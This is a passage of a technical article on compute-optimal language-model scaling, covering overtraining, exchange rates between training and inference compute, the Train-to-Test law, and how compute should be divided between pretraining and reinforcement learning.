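Without inference, this is the Chinchilla condition. If inference takes as much compute as training, the bracket equals 2. The best model is then so small that 1 per cent more parameters would lower the loss twice as much as 1 per cent more data. The developer still shouldn't add parameters, because they increase the compute needed for every later answer, while extra training data doesn't. Training a small model on more tokens than would minimise the loss for its training compute is called overtraining.

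For the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, inference compute equals training compute after 4.2 billion answers of 1,000 tokens, or 42 million answers of 100,000 tokens. A service answering a million questions a day would reach that point in eleven and a half years with the short answers and six weeks with the long ones. Attention over the long answers nearly doubles Chinchilla's compute per token, which shortens the six weeks to about 22 days.

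Sardana and colleagues calculate that a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects 2 trillion tokens of inference would save 17 per cent of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and 10 trillion inference tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28 per cent.

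The savings are larger in money than in FLOPs because generating text one token at a time makes poor use of the hardware. Sardana and colleagues assume that training uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity and generation only 1 per cent. Under that assumption, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that processes 2 trillion tokens at inference uses only 1.3 per cent more total FLOPs than the model of equal quality that needs the fewest, but it costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest model of that quality. Chinchilla's inference would take as much chip time as its training after 84 million answers of 1,000 tokens. Serving many users together raises utilisation, so a busy service would reach that point after more answers.

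Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that loss kept falling as the amount of data per parameter grew. A 150-million-parameter model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and larger models were still improving at the highest ratios they were tested at, up to 1,000. However, the loss fell more slowly than a scaling law fitted to ordinary training runs would predict.

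Loss predictions based on the published Chinchilla coefficients can be misleading. Taken literally, the coefficients imply that a 17.5-billion-parameter model trained on 5.2 trillion tokens would match Chinchilla's loss while using 7 per cent less compute in training and a quarter as much per answer. According to Sardana and colleagues, Besiroglu and colleagues found that rounding in the published coefficients significantly biases such predictions.

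Developers have nevertheless moved far toward training smaller models on more data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that the size of released models, relative to the Chinchilla optimum for their training compute, has roughly halved every 15 months.

### Measured exchange rates

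The lifetime-cost formula assumes that every model answers in the same way. If a model can use more compute on each answer, the developer also needs to know how much training compute a given amount of extra inference compute can replace.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and inference compute in the game of Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero agents of different sizes, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had them play with search trees of different sizes. On a 9 × 9 board, an agent trained with ten times more compute needed about 15 times less search to play equally well, down to a tree with a single position. The trees had at most 512 positions, so at this rate search could make up for at most a 200-fold cut in training compute. Jones was surprised that the two were so close. His explanation is that search has to find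 a good move only in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position.

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson collected similar estimates for several techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces them in powers of ten. The table converts them to multiples. The values in its last column are calculated assuming a constant rate over the whole range.

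| Technique | Largest change in training | Matching change in inference | Inference change per tenfold change in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search in games | 40× | 40× | 10× |
| Pruning (removing weights) | 10× | 10× | 10× |
| Overtraining | 16× | 5× | 4× |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 100× |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 10× | 28× | 28× |

Overtraining can cut inference compute fivefold, but this takes up to 16 times as much training compute. Repeated sampling with a checker that uses little compute allows by far the largest trade between training and inference, but it increases inference compute by a much larger factor than it saves in training. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that each technique can cut either training or inference compute about tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold.

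Epoch AI used this rule to work out how a developer should divide a budget. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If it could train with ten times the compute and answer equally well with a tenth of the inference, the total would fall from 101 units to 20. More generally, if a tenfold cut in training requires r times as much inference, the total is lowest when

training compute / inference compute = log₁₀ r

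With Jones's rate of 15, training should get 54 per cent of the total. Even at a rate of 100, it should get only two thirds.

Under this rule, the best number of inference tokens per question depends on how many questions the model will answer. At a rate of 15, Chinchilla's training budget should be matched with about 3.6 trillion tokens of inference. That allows 3,600 tokens per question for a billion questions, or 3.6 million per question for a million. Someone with a few very hard problems should therefore use far more inference on each than a general chat service does, as long as the extra tokens help.

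Early results with language models showed how much the exchange rate between training and inference compute depends on the inference procedure. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, reported that a small model could beat one 14 times larger at equal FLOPs, on problems that the small model sometimes solved. By choosing the search method according to a problem's difficulty, they matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, so a better procedure alone can change the exchange rate by up to a factor of four. They didn't count the compute for estimating difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem. On the hardest fifth of the problems, no search method made much progress.

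"Equal FLOPs" can also mean very different inference budgets. Suppose both models train on D tokens and the larger one, with M times the parameters, would generate D_inf tokens in its lifetime. At the same total compute, the smaller model can generate

M + 3(M − 1) · D/D_inf

times as many tokens. With M = 14, that is 404 times as many if D_inf is a tenth of D, but only 18 times as many if D_inf is ten times D. Extra inference therefore looks best when the models answer few questions.

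*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model using search beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. The search relied on a separately trained process reward model, and the best strategy depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem.

Ruiloba Portilla made a more recent estimate from public test results. He grouped models by training compute, averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use, and estimated how many tokens each group needed to reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOPs needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The difference is a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, although he reports it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.

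The exchange rate of 14 is measured in tokens, and converting it to FLOPs depends on the sizes of the models. If the models followed the Chinchilla law, those with a tenth of the training compute would be about 3.2 times smaller and use about 3.2 times less compute per token, so the exchange rate in FLOPs would be about 4.6. If the groups had the same average model size and differed only in the length of training, the rate would still be 14. Better training methods may also account for part of the gap, since the groups contain models from different companies and years.

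### Harder tasks and more compute per task

The exchange rate between training and inference compute also depends on problem size. In Laber and colleagues' addition tests, accuracy decayed exponentially with the length of the list, with a decay scale of about 26 numbers for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 364 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows how many samples the small model needs to match one attempt by the large one, assuming that both models are perfect on the shortest lists, their accuracy falls towards zero on the longest, attempts are independent, and a checker recognises the right sum.

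| Numbers in the list | Small model, one attempt | Large model, one attempt | Samples the small model needs | Small model's compute relative to the large model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 13 | 0.27× |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | 1,700 | 36× |

On short lists, the small model needs just over a quarter of the compute that the large model needs, but on long lists it needs 36 times as much. A benchmark that mixes short and long lists would give an average exchange rate that is wrong for both.

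Comparisons at equal compute must use the same tasks, because extra tokens replace training only if they go into more effort on the same task rather than into finishing longer tasks.

The distinction also affects which model to train. Longer jobs and more effort per job both increase D_inf, so the lifetime-cost formula gives a smaller optimal model in either case. But longer jobs also put small models at a greater disadvantage, which a law based on average loss can't capture.

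Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models shows a similar pattern. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, its score rose about five times as much as the smaller model's for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, an easier test of tool use, the smaller model's score rose more. Each model's gain was measured between only two effort settings, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

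### The Train-to-Test law

In April 2026, Roberts, Cho and colleagues published a law that chooses a model's size, its training data and its number of samples together. Their paper, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, sets two separate budgets:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

Here k is the number of independent samples, and C_inf is the inference compute per token position in the answer, summed over all samples. Using the whole budget gives k = C_inf/(2N), so halving the model size doubles the number of samples.

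They model the benefit of sampling in two ways. The first adds a term to the Chinchilla law and predicts the average of −log pass@k over the questions in a task:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

With k = C_inf/2N, the last term grows with N, because a larger model gets fewer samples. For a fixed training budget, the optimum satisfies

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

The extra term on the right has the same effect as D_inf in the lifetime-cost formula, and moves the optimum towards a smaller model.

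The second version predicts accuracy directly. It assumes that success rates across questions follow a beta distribution. The mean μ and the concentration ν of this distribution depend on L̂, the loss that an ordinary Chinchilla law predicts for N and D:

μ = θ₂ / (1 + exp(θ₁(L̂ − θ₀))) and ν = exp(θ₃ + θ₄L̂)

The five θ values are fitted constants. The expected score is then

pass@k = 1 − B(μν, (1 − μ)ν + k) / B(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

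where B( , ) is the beta function. A lower loss raises the average success rate and also changes how widely the questions vary in difficulty.

Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. An earlier project had trained 85 of them near the Chinchilla ratio, and the group trained the other 21 far beyond it. As a test, they fitted both versions to the first 85 models and predicted the results of the other 21. The average error was 2.8 per cent for the loss version and 8.4 per cent for the accuracy version, and both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

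The table compares the best overtrained model with the best Chinchilla-style model on four of the eight tasks. Every model was trained with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and had 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token for inference. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. The two tasks marked "synthetic" consist of short questions written by language models.

| Task | Overtrained model | Samples | Pass@k | Chinchilla-style model | Samples | Pass@k |
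|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 37 million | 27 | 49.9% | 455 million | 2.2 | 27.3% |
| Arithmetic reasoning (synthetic) | 37 million | 27 | 57.9% | 901 million | 1.1 | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge (synthetic) | 84 million | 12 | 14.6% | 901 million | 1.1 | 5.8% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 149 million | 7 | 0.14% | 611 million | 1.6 | 0.07% |

In the LAMBADA case, the small model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and the larger one on about 9 billion, or 21 per parameter. The ARC-Easy scores are far below the 25 per cent that guessing would give on the multiple-choice version of the test, because here a model has to write out the answer instead of choosing from a list.

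These scores don't include the cost of finding the correct answer among the samples. In the LAMBADA case, a verifier with a billion parameters would use the entire inference budget to process one sample. Checking the small model's 27 samples would take 27 times the budget, while checking the larger model's two would take about twice the budget.

The law has other limits. All the models have fewer than a billion parameters, but the group extrapolates to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOPs, almost 400,000 times its largest. All samples have the same length, so the law can't represent a model that uses its whole inference budget on one long chain of reasoning. The models also weren't trained with reinforcement learning, which changes both the average success rate and the spread. And because the training and inference budgets are separate, the law doesn't account for how many questions the model will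 answer. The direction of the result is more believable than any exact ratio, because it follows from how the number of samples falls as the model grows.

### What overtraining costs later

Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. Roberts and colleagues note that their own results fit this finding. When they fine-tuned their models on three question-answering tasks, the best ratio of tokens to parameters moved part of the way back towards the Chinchilla ratio. The overtrained models still scored higher after fine-tuning. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the best overtrained model scored 66.8 per cent and the best Chinchilla-style model scored 57.6 per cent.

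Overtraining can also make a model harder to run at low precision, with its weights rounded to fewer bits. Kumar and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) that rounding after training damages a model more if it has trained on more tokens, and that further pretraining can eventually make the rounded model worse. This weakens part of the case for small models, because Sardana and colleagues' cost estimates assume that developers can round weights to 8 bits for inference without losing quality. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits uses as much memory as one with 32 billion at 4 bits, so where memory is the limit, a larger model with less overtraining may be better.

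A small model may also be unable to learn some tasks. Ruiloba Portilla cites Huang and colleagues, who found a critical size below which models don't learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity. Sardana and colleagues saw no such limit in the average loss, but rare tasks contribute little to that average.

### Laws that include reinforcement learning

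A reasoning model adds further costs. If it will answer Q questions with k samples of t tokens each, its total compute is roughly

6ND + C_RL + Q(2Nkt + V)

where C_RL is the compute for reinforcement learning and V is the compute for checking the answers to one question. A complete law would predict performance from N, D, C_RL, k and t together. The laws published in 2026 cover parts of this.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the division between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They used chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written lines of play, and then used GRPO on puzzles, with a reward only for a completely correct solution. Their law for the share of puzzles solved in one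 attempt is

R = f(L(N, D)) + g(N, D) · log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss and C_ref is a fixed reference of 10²⁰ FLOPs. The first term is the score after that much reinforcement learning, and g is the gain from each further tenfold increase. Lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score, with a rank correlation of −0.99. The slope g rose with the number of pretraining tokens, so longer pretraining also increased the gain from further reinforcement learning. The law is linear in log compute, so it can't describe a run approaching its ceiling and applies only to runs well below it.

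For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. Extrapolating the law gave a best share of about 20 per cent at the budget where the best model size is 50 million parameters, and 28 per cent where it is 680 million. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but the figures are not directly comparable because chess is too different from language.

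The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the number given by the Chinchilla ratio. This is consistent with the Train-to-Test law because Shen and colleagues don't count inference after training. Counting it should move the optimum towards smaller models.

The best division also depends on how many attempts the model will get. Reinforcement learning steadily raised pass@1, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning made correct moves that had been rare more likely, but it also reinforced wrong ones. A service that draws 16 answers and can check them may therefore do better with more pretraining, while one that gives a single answer should use more reinforcement learning. The group found similar relationships between pretraining and reinforcement learning in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics,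 but didn't work out the best division for it.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size for reinforcement learning also follows a power law in training compute, as do the best batch size and learning rate.

The reinforcement-learning budget must also be divided. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) splits it into generating attempts, updating the weights and running the scorer. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with small adapters, rewards were highest when updates used about 72 per cent of the compute if simple rules scored the answers, and about 44 per cent if a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored them. The second share is lower partly because the reward model itself uses some of the budget.

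The test results can't show which type of reward is the better use of the budget. The best version for each type scored between 69.8 and 71.4 per cent on 500 mathematics problems, and this range is smaller than the sampling error of each score, which is about two points.
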